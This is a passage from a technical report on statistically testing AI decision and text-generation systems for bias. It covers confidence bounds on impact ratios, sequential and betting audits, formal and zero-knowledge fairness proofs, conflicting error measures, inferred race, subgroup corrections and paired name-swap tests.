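| 40 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.37 | Yes | No |
| 200 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.76 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.83 | No | Yes |

The two rules give different results in every row. In the last row, the sample is large enough to show both that the rates differ and that the difference is within the four-fifths limit. A company that treated every significant difference as a violation would flag this tool, although it has the best evidence of compliance in the table.

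A provider can work out in advance how much data it needs. If the sample shows rates of exactly 50% and 45%, the lower bound reaches 0.80 with about 434 people per group. But samples vary, so a tool with those true rates would pass about half the time with that many people. To pass four times in five, it would need about 990 people per group.

Small groups make it hard to show that a tool meets the standard. Even if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the lower bound on the ratio of their selection rates is 0.79. If an employer selects 15 of 30 applicants from an ethnic minority and the comparison group's rate is also 50%, the bound cannot rise above 0.74, however large the comparison group is. The employer could combine several years of data if the tool has stayed the same. Otherwise, the employer can't yet tell whether the tool meets the standard.

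### Showing that a difference is small enough

Comparing the lower bound with 0.80 is a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The test is one-sided, so if it checks only whether women are selected nearly as often as men, a tool that selects women twice as often as men will pass.

An equivalence test sets limits in both directions. For the impact ratio, the tester might require the true value to be above 0.80 and below 1.25, which is 1 ÷ 0.80. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and the system passes only if it passes both. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.97, so the tool passes. Drug regulators commonly use the same limits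 when they compare how much of a generic drug and of the original reaches the bloodstream.

Statistical methods cannot determine the margin. Lowering the limit from 0.80 to 0.75 would change the result with 200 people per group to a pass without any new data. The tester therefore has to set the margin in advance, like any other threshold.

### Pass rates and searches that find nothing

The same reasoning applies to tests that count acceptable answers. Suppose a rule requires 90% of a chatbot's answers to be acceptable, and 900 out of 1,000 are. If the rule concerns the sampled answers, as China's 90% limit does, the chatbot meets it. If the rule concerns the chatbot's true rate over all such questions, 900 is not enough to show that it complies, because a chatbot with a true rate of 89% would score 900 or more about one time in six.

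To have 95% confidence that the true rate is at least r, the number of acceptable answers among n must be at least about:

n × r + 1.645 × √(n × r × (1 − r))

For 1,000 questions and a required rate of 90%, the pass mark is 916. A clearly good system, with a true rate of 93%, would still meet this stricter requirement about 96% of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 91% complies with the standard but would fail the test nearly three times in four, so its developer would need a longer test to show compliance.

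Searches for rare faults need even more data. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 independent probes and finds no leak of personal data. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of finding no leaks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After n probes without a leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which here is 1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million similar questions would leak about 10,000 times. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 probes without a leak.

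These calculations assume that the probes are independent and resemble the questions people will ask. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 results provide much less evidence than results from 300 unrelated questions would. The 1% bound also does not apply to attackers who choose their questions more cleverly than the tester did.

### Allowing an inconclusive result

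A test can allow an inconclusive result instead of forcing a verdict from weak data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit for outsiders who can only query a model. The auditor sends one query at a time and, after each answer, decides whether to declare compliance, declare a violation or continue. The audit is inconclusive if the evidence is still unclear after 4,000 queries or when the test records run out.

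Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap between men and women. They ran the audit 20 times for each model. When the gap in positive predictions was about 0.17, the audit found the violation every time, after about 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 0.08 among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the audit reached no conclusion in 70% to 80% of runs.

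No run cleared a model that violated the limit, but two of the 20 runs on one compliant model wrongly declared a violation. So few runs give only a rough guide to the error rates, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not guarantee any particular rate. Their settings also make compliance easier to declare than violation. To declare a violation, the auditor needs data that fit the best violating explanation 16 times better than the best compliant one. To declare compliance, the data need to fit the best compliant explanation only 4.75 times better than the best violating one. A regulator that worried most about clearing noncompliant systems, as Marino and Lane do, would want to swap the two thresholds.

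### What formal verification adds

All these tests draw conclusions from examples. Formal verification instead analyzes the model mathematically to try to prove a statement about every input in a defined range, or about a population described by probabilities.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that takes a decision program and a model of the population. It calculates upper and lower limits on each group's chance of a good outcome, then narrows them until it can prove that the ratio of the groups' chances is above or below the threshold. In one example, a hiring program uses only an applicant's college ranking and years of experience, but people from a minority tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare proved that the ratio was below 0.90. When the programmers gave experience five times as much weight, it proved that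 the ratio was above 0.90.

Albarghouthi and colleagues then tested 13 small programs for predicting income, each with three population models. The tool settled 32 of the 39 cases, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair at a ratio of 0.85. Of the 11 programs it proved fair under the simplest population model, six were unfair under a more realistic one. The simplest model treated all personal characteristics as unrelated, so no other input could stand in for sex. The value of a fairness proof therefore depends on how accurately the population model describes the people it covers.

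The programs were also very small, and the largest neural network on which FairSquare could reach a verdict had two hidden neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) reports that FairSquare failed on all the ordinary feed-forward networks in its comparison, while a newer method handled each model within a second.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks whether a neural network can ever give different results to two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race. This extends a paired test to every possible input. Fairify divides the inputs into regions, removes the neurons that have no effect within each region, and gives the smaller network to a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample.

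Biswas and Rajan applied Fairify to 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Without these simplifications, the solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. With them, it settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when allowed an hour. All 22 contained violations, and Fairify did not certify any network as fair across all its inputs. It did certify parts of networks, and in one credit model it proved 199 of the 201 regions fair and found violations in the other two.

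In one counterexample, the predicted result for an 89-year-old who worked 59 hours a week changed with race. The violation is real, but it may affect few actual people. A model that never receives race as an input would satisfy the property automatically, but it could still be as unfair as the hiring program in FairSquare's example. Fairify sometimes removes neurons that are only probably inactive. The proof then covers the reduced network, so the company would have to deploy that version to benefit from it.

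*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) trains a network to satisfy the property from the start, which avoids having to find a proof for a finished model.

### Proofs about a hidden model

Formal verification requires access to the model, which companies often want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that hides the model but prevents anyone from swapping it later. It can then prove that the sealed model produced a stated test result.

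*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this method to give each customer a personal certificate of how far their other details could change before a protected attribute could affect the decision. On the German Credit data, producing a certificate took about 1.17 minutes on average, and the customer could check it in seconds. But someone still has to decide whether a distance of, say, 0.3 is enough. Yadav and colleagues used networks with only two small hidden layers and warn that the method may not be practical for very large models.

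*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a method that does most of the work when customers are not waiting for an answer. The company uses a set of test data to prove that its model meets a limit, then answers customers at nearly normal speed. Each customer sends the auditor a sealed record of the question and answer. The auditor later checks a sample of these records and obtains a proof that the gap among real customers was within the limit, without seeing their data. This guards against a company that chooses easy test data or uses a different model after the test. The guarantee assumes that the company, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that customers give true information.

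*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average scores without running the model on individual records. It uses the model's weights and summary facts about the population, such as the average of each input in each group, which could come from a census. The result covers any population that matches those facts, but a high limit does not show that the model is unfair, because the true gap may be much smaller.

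| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Impact ratio for an assumed population | 2 hidden neurons (largest network settled) | Up to 15 minutes for each of two stages |
| Fairify | No result depends on the protected attribute alone | 318 neurons | 30 to 60 minutes per model |
| FairProof | How far fairness extends around one person's data | Hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons | About 1.17 minutes per person on German Credit |
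| OATH | Gap among actual customers is within a limit | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds for the customer, 9.7 seconds per decision in the audit |
| FairZK | Upper limit on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per model |

The times are not directly comparable because each system proves something different. Even the largest of these models is very small compared with current language models, which have billions of parameters.

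With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to trust the company's arithmetic, but the result is still subject to sampling error. If a company proves that its hidden model scored 0.90 on 200 people per group, the lower bound is still 0.76. The choice of data matters just as much. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a certified pass on test data known to the provider need not hold on fresh data, and that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable. It also found that auditors need fresh test data independent of the model and its training.

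### One version, one population, one period

A verified result holds only for the system, people and time period that the test covered. A lender might be able to say that version 4.2 of its model, used on personal loan applicants in Spain between January and June, had an impact ratio by sex of at least 0.80, with 95% confidence. That result would not support the much broader claim that "our lending model is fair".

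The version is the easiest of the three to control. A commitment or an ordinary digital fingerprint can show whether the model has changed. But the system also includes the rules around the model, such as the score needed for approval. If a lender raises that score from 600 to 650, both groups' approval rates change while the model's fingerprint stays the same.

A system's test result can change because the population changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than €2,000 a month, and the lender begins advertising in a region where fewer women earn that much. The impact ratio falls even though the rule is the same. Marino and Lane point out that modern AI systems change so often that human assessors may finish their work on a version that is already out of date. They want automated checks to use current information and finish quickly, because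 old data can produce both false passes and false alarms.

### Monitoring over time

Repeating an ordinary test every month makes a false alarm more likely. If a perfectly fair system has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Retesting also weakens the pass-on-evidence rule. If a provider can keep retesting with fresh data, a system exactly on the limit has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

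Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every decision. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system favours one group. Each round compares the results of one person from each group:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (result for A − result for B))

The result is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With a bet of 0.4, the gambler's wealth grows by 40% if the system approves only the person from group A, and shrinks by 40% if it approves only the person from group B. It stays the same if both get the same result. If the system treats the groups equally, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore raise a flag at $20 and limit the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor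 checks the results.

If the true approval rates were 50% and 30%, an auditor who always bet 0.4 would reach $20 after roughly 75 pairs on average. In practice the auditor does not know which group the system favours, so the method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it using earlier results.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only when it raised false alarms more than half the time. Correcting for the repeated tests reduced the false alarms but made detection slower than betting. In another trial, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the gambler's wealth then began to grow.

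The method can also allow a tolerance, so that it flags only gaps larger than, say, 0.05. Gaps just above the tolerance then take much longer to detect than larger ones. Under Chugg and colleagues' formula, the expected wait grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ (gap − tolerance)², so a gap of 0.06 could take more than 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 0.10.

This is still a pass-by-default test, because its null hypothesis is that the model is fair. A year without a flag may mean that the system was fair, that too few people used it, or that a gap appeared and closed again before the gambler won enough. To verify compliance, an auditor can reverse the bets, so that one gambler wins when the gap in favour of group A is smaller than the tolerance and another wins when the gap in favour of group B is. The auditor has evidence that the gap was within the limit only when both gamblers have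 reached $20. That evidence covers the decisions made so far, and both gamblers have to start again with $1 if the provider releases a new version.

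## How is bias tested in systems that make decisions about people?

Selection rates measure how often each group gets a favourable decision, but not whether those decisions were right. A hiring tool could select men and women at equal rates while choosing qualified men and picking women at random. Error-based measures can detect this by comparing each decision with what later proved true, such as whether an applicant could do the job or a borrower repaid.

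### Counting the errors

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A confusion matrix sorts the applicants by the tool's decision and by whether they are actually qualified.

| | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positives: 400 in A, 160 in B | False negatives: 100 in A, 40 in B |
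| Not qualified | False positives: 100 in A, 40 in B | True negatives: 400 in A, 760 in B |

Most error-based measures use three rates from this table:

miss rate = false negatives ÷ all qualified people

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ all unqualified people

precision = true positives ÷ all recommended people

The tool has a 20% miss rate and 80% precision in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Whether it passes depends on which of these measures fits the complaint being tested.

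| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers | This tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Miss rate | The tool overlooks more of the qualified people in my group | Pass |
| Equalised odds | Miss rate and false-positive rate | The tool's mistakes help or hurt one group more than another | Fail |
| Predictive parity | Precision | A recommendation is less reliable for my group, so employers will discount it | Pass |
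| Calibration | Share of qualified people at each score | The same score means different things for different groups | Needs scores |

The tool's impact ratio is only 0.40, because it recommends half of group A and a fifth of group B.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds as alternatives to equal selection rates. A tool that makes no errors passes both, but so does a tool that recommends everyone, because it misses nobody and has a false-positive rate of 100% in each group. A fairness test therefore needs an accuracy requirement as well. Both measures also use only decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test limited to those data can distinguish certain situations that have different causes and that people might therefore judge differently.

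Which error harms a person also depends on what a positive result means. In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant, but in a tool that labels defendants as high-risk, a false positive hurts the defendant. A testing program that checks only false negative rates would overlook defendants wrongly labeled high-risk.

Many tools produce a score and leave the cutoff to the user. Calibration tests the score itself, and a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose 60% of people who score 6 and 90% of people who score 9 are qualified in both groups, and an employer accepts anyone with either score. If half of the people accepted from group A scored 9, precision for that group is 75%. If only a quarter of those accepted from group B scored 9, precision for that group is 67.5%.

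### Why the measures conflict

The hiring tool could not have passed every test in the table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the rates together:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The last term gives the share of positive cases that the tool finds. Precision determines the number of false positives per true positive. At 80% precision, there is one false positive for every four true positives. The first term converts the result from a share of the positive cases into a share of the negative cases.

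The equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. Retraining the tool cannot close this gap while precision stays at 80% and the miss rate at 20% in both groups, because the groups' base rates differ.

The equation helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would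 make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict for scores, without any cutoff. They use a stricter form of calibration, in which 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must be positive cases. They also require positive cases to have the same average score in each group, and negative cases likewise. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of positive cases, which means that:

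average score of negative cases = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × (1 − average score of positive cases)

If a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. When positive cases have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, negative cases therefore average 0.30 in a group with a 50% base rate and 0.075 in a group with a 20% base rate. The groups can match on both averages only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with positive cases averaging exactly 1.

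### What a tolerance can fix

These proofs concern exact equality, but most practical tests allow some difference. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, in which the conditions can all nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that tolerating small differences between groups often makes it much easier to satisfy several fairness measures at once. They counted the combinations of miss rates, false-positive rates and precision that would keep two groups within a given tolerance on all three measures. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

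For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and the limit on differences between them is 5 points. If precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in both groups, the false-positive rates are 20% and 13.3%, a difference of 6.7 points. If precision is instead 82% in the first group and 78% in the second, and the miss rates are 22% and 18%, the false-positive rates are 17.1% and 15.4%. The differences in all three measures are then within the limit.

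With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same adjustment leaves false-positive rates of 17.1% and 5.8%, so the tool still fails. A more precise tool could pass. With 95% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups, its false-positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%.

Bell and colleagues then tested whether a list of people from each real dataset could meet the limits on all three measures without losing precision, when 30% of the list had to be errors.

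| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | All |
| Travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

The search used the true outcomes to choose each list, so it shows that a suitable list exists, but a developer who has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find it. Even so, a provider should not use the impossibility results as an excuse for testing only one measure, because it can calculate from its own base rates and tolerances whether the measures conflict.

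### A pass depends on the label

Error-based tests treat the recorded outcome, or label, as the truth, but sometimes there is no recorded outcome. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it cannot count its false negatives directly. In other cases, the label exists but measures the wrong thing.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the tool automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk as candidates for this care, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

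The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next year as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

A calibration test with cost as the label would have found little wrong with the tool, because Black and white patients with similar risk scores had similar costs. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

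The tool understated Black patients' needs when its scores were compared with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The two results are compatible because the health system spent on average $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to evidence that distrust and doctors' attitudes reduce the care that Black patients receive. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

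In a simulation to estimate the effect, healthier white patients just above the cutoff were replaced with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients the tool automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
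|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three models predicted roughly equally well, but the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Human review did little to correct the original tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

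The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The bias was a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An automated test that took its label from the developer's data would have made the same mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had independent health records and asked what the programme was for.

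### When nobody recorded the group

A test by race or sex also needs to know each person's race or sex. US lenders often lack this information for loans other than mortgages, so auditors may infer it. The usual method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. For each race, it multiplies two numbers:

share of people with the surname who belong to that race × share of that race's population who live in the area

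The method divides each product by the total to get the probabilities. Suppose 40% of people with a given surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in every 100,000 Black people and 1 in every 100,000 white people live in the person's neighbourhood. The products are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.6, so the method gives a 67% chance that the person is Black.

*STRATA* (2025), which presents an alternative to BISG, reports that BISG was wrong for 15.1% of people in Florida's voter records. It often labelled members of racial minorities as white if they lived in affluent areas. These mistakes can make a gap between racial groups look smaller than it is, or show a gap that doesn't exist.

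Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The groups are the same size, and the method used to infer race mislabels a random 15% of each. Each inferred group then includes some members of the other, so the measured approval rates are 57.75% and 47.25%. The ratio rises to 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold, and the lender passes the four-fifths test when it should have failed.

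The method can also show a disparity that doesn't exist if the mislabelled people have an unusually high approval rate. Suppose another lender approves 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 500 of 1,000 Black applicants. The method mislabels 200 Black applicants in affluent areas as white, and the lender approved 170 of them. The inferred approval rates are 56% for white applicants and 41% for Black applicants. The inferred ratio is therefore 0.74, although the true ratio is 1.

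*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) derives conditions for errors in each direction. It also finds that the result is sensitive to the probability cutoff an auditor uses to assign someone to a group. In the surname example, the person counts as Black with a cutoff of 50% but not 80%. An auditor can avoid the cutoff by counting the person as 67% Black and 33% white, which removes some sources of error but not all.

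More accurate inference doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the damage depends on which people the method misclassifies. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that inferred attributes alone are generally not enough to determine the true disparity. Training a model to be fair across the inferred groups doesn't guarantee fairness across the true ones either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model's outputs can be independent of an inferred attribute and still depend on the true one.

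An auditor can use inferred race to flag possible bias, especially if the gap is large under several reasonable cutoffs. To verify a ratio of 0.80, the auditor would also need evidence about the inference errors in the same population, for instance from a sample of applicants who volunteered their race.

### Combined groups and repeated tests

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating combinations of sex and race unequally. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) describes hiring that disadvantages white men and Black women in this way. Suppose a company hires 20 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. It has hired 40% of each sex and 40% of each race, so both impact ratios are 1. Across the four combined groups, the lowest impact ratio is 0.33 (20% divided by 60%).

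Testing intersectional groups requires more tests, each on a smaller group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) audits models trained on the COMPAS data by race, age and sex. With six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, there are 83 possible groups: 11 defined by one attribute, 36 by two and 36 by all three.

A system can pass a bias test however badly it treats a group if the group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before even a 100% refusal rate is significant. At that overall rate, the system would refuse all 35 members by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9^35 ≈ 0.025).

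Testing many groups also makes false alarms likely. If the results are independent, testing 20 groups at the 5% level carries a 64% risk of at least one false alarm, the same as 20 monthly tests. In an audit of 83 groups, about four would fail on average even if the system were fair.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one is run at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the tests miss more real violations. With 100 people per group, a test at the 5% level detects a difference between true selection rates of 50% and 30% about 83% of the time. At the 0.25% level, it detects the difference only about 44% of the time.

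A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to audit many subgroups. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit, which is its position in the list × 5% ÷ the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags its group and every group earlier in the list.

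| Group | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Uncorrected at 0.05 | Bonferroni at 0.01 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No flag | No flag | No flag |

Software that searches for the worst-treated subgroup needs similar care because it makes many comparisons. In simulations, *FairTree* (2026) kept the false-alarm rate close to 5%. A rival tool, SliceLine, also found real problems, but its false-alarm rate was "severely inflated" at the setting chosen for the comparison.

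All these corrections make it easier for a system to pass simply because the test found no significant gap. A provider could even add irrelevant groups to the audit so that the stricter threshold hides a real gap. An audit meant to verify compliance should instead require it to be demonstrated for each group separately, using that group's confidence bound. If the system passes only when every group meets this requirement at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing it is at most 5%, without any correction. However, a single small group can then leave the whole result inconclusive.

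### How stable are the verdicts?

Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test records 20 times, training a new model each time. For one small group, the difference in favourable outcomes exceeded a fixed limit of 0.10 in about half of the splits. Under their significance test, the data did not show a violation in any split. This is weak evidence that the group was treated fairly, because the test passes a system unless the data show a violation. In a large group from census data, the test flagged a gap that was within the fixed limit.

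*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) found similar instability in classifiers trained on samples of 1,000 records from several public datasets. Their fairness scores varied widely, particularly on a dataset of home-equity loans. Each sample produced a different model, so some of this variation reflects real differences between models, not just measurement error.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only how the computer carried out the arithmetic, keeping the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed. A faster but less precise setting changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only 38% of the people affected on either processor were affected on both. The change in arithmetic alone did not alter any of the planned, unweighted audit verdicts.

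More aggressive ways of saving computing power had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a 24-billion-parameter model in FP8, an eight-bit number format, it selected 54% of people in an employment dataset instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, below the limit of 0.05, so the model passed a test it had previously failed. The equalised-odds gap also fell below the limit. When Zhang and Chu made the FP8 version select as many people as the original, it failed the selection-rate test again.

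Most verdicts were stable, and confidence intervals helped identify which ones might change. For the smaller language model and two types of conventional model, the deployment settings reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. Treating those 17 as inconclusive would have avoided all six reversals. An auditor should also test the version that the company uses, in the same number format.

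*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics conflict for the same model and applies it to face recognition. Auditors can report such conflicts without an index by publishing every metric they calculated, which also makes it harder to keep trying metrics until the model passes one.

### From a gap to a legal finding

Even a large, stable gap between groups is relevant only to the first step of a disparate-impact case under US employment law. The later steps concern business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), an alternative counts only if the employer could find it without undue hardship.

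Automated testing can help with both steps. To support a claim of business necessity, an employer might show that the tool's scores predict job performance. A program can measure how well the scores predict performance ratings, but a court has to decide whether the employer's goal is legitimate and whether the ratings are a fair measure of performance. If supervisors rate women unfairly, a tool that accurately predicts their ratings may repeat the unfairness.

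Searching for less discriminatory alternatives is much easier with software than it was with paper tests and interviews. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often train many equally accurate models and choose one with less disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that companies should make reasonable efforts to find them. In the health-care tool, for example, changing the label removed most of the measured bias without new input data.

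Suppose an employer's model has an accuracy of 84.0% and an impact ratio of 0.72, and an alternative has an accuracy of 83.8% and a ratio of 0.86. A program can find the alternative, but it cannot determine whether a model that is 0.2 percentage points less accurate serves the employer's goal equally well. If the employer chose the alternative from 50 candidates, luck may have raised its ratio on the test data. The employer would need to measure the ratio again on fresh records before relying on it.

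## How is bias tested in systems that generate text?

Bias measures for decision systems count outcomes, such as loans approved or applicants rejected. A chatbot that writes a job reference produces no such outcome, so the tester has to choose what to count, such as how often references praise women for kindness and men for ability. The result can also depend on how the tester words the request, and a model may answer the same request differently each time.

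If a language model recommends a decision, testers can still use the group measures to compare groups, which IMDA's Starter Kit calls parity testing. They need a fixed way to turn a reply into a decision, and each group must include enough people with each correct answer, such as both qualified and unqualified women. IMDA advises running the test set several times and fixing any inconsistency before comparing groups. An employer whose priority is to avoid missing good candidates can compare miss rates, provided a person reviews the recommendations and can catch unqualified candidates. If nobody reviews them, precision is the safer measure.

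Often nobody knows the correct answers. The tester can then run a paired test, which IMDA calls perturbation testing.

### A paired test, step by step

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview. The tester first chooses an attribute that should not affect the decision, here ethnicity, and then makes two matched copies of each of 1,000 résumés, one with a name more common among white Americans and one with a name more common among Black Americans. IMDA recommends changing one detail at a time, but also testing combinations of attributes and indirect cues. In Singapore, for example, "completed National Service" suggests that an applicant is a male citizen even if the résumé doesn't mention sex.

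Careless matching can create a gap where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found this problem in their own data in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They tested whether rewording the instructions changed how models rated Black and white applicants, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications. The apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 when they separated race from the content of the application.

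The model then evaluates each copy several times, say five, and the tester records the majority answer. Repeats reduce random variation, but the sample size is still 1,000 pairs. A simple rule can score a yes or no. For longer replies, the tester can compare scores or rankings, or have a person or a judge model check whether the explanation has changed. A judge model is a language model that grades outputs, and it makes errors of its own. Checking the explanation matters because a candidate may get an interview under either name but receive a stereotyped assessment under one of them.

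Suppose the results are:

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 500 | 50 |
| White name: reject | 30 | 420 |

The model interviews 55% of applicants with white names and 53% with Black names. The name changed the decision in 80 pairs, so the decision-flip rate is 8%. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only those 80 pairs:

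statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favoured each name, 50 and 30, so the statistic is 4.5. If names made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 55% with 53% would give a p-value of 0.37 and would not detect the gap.

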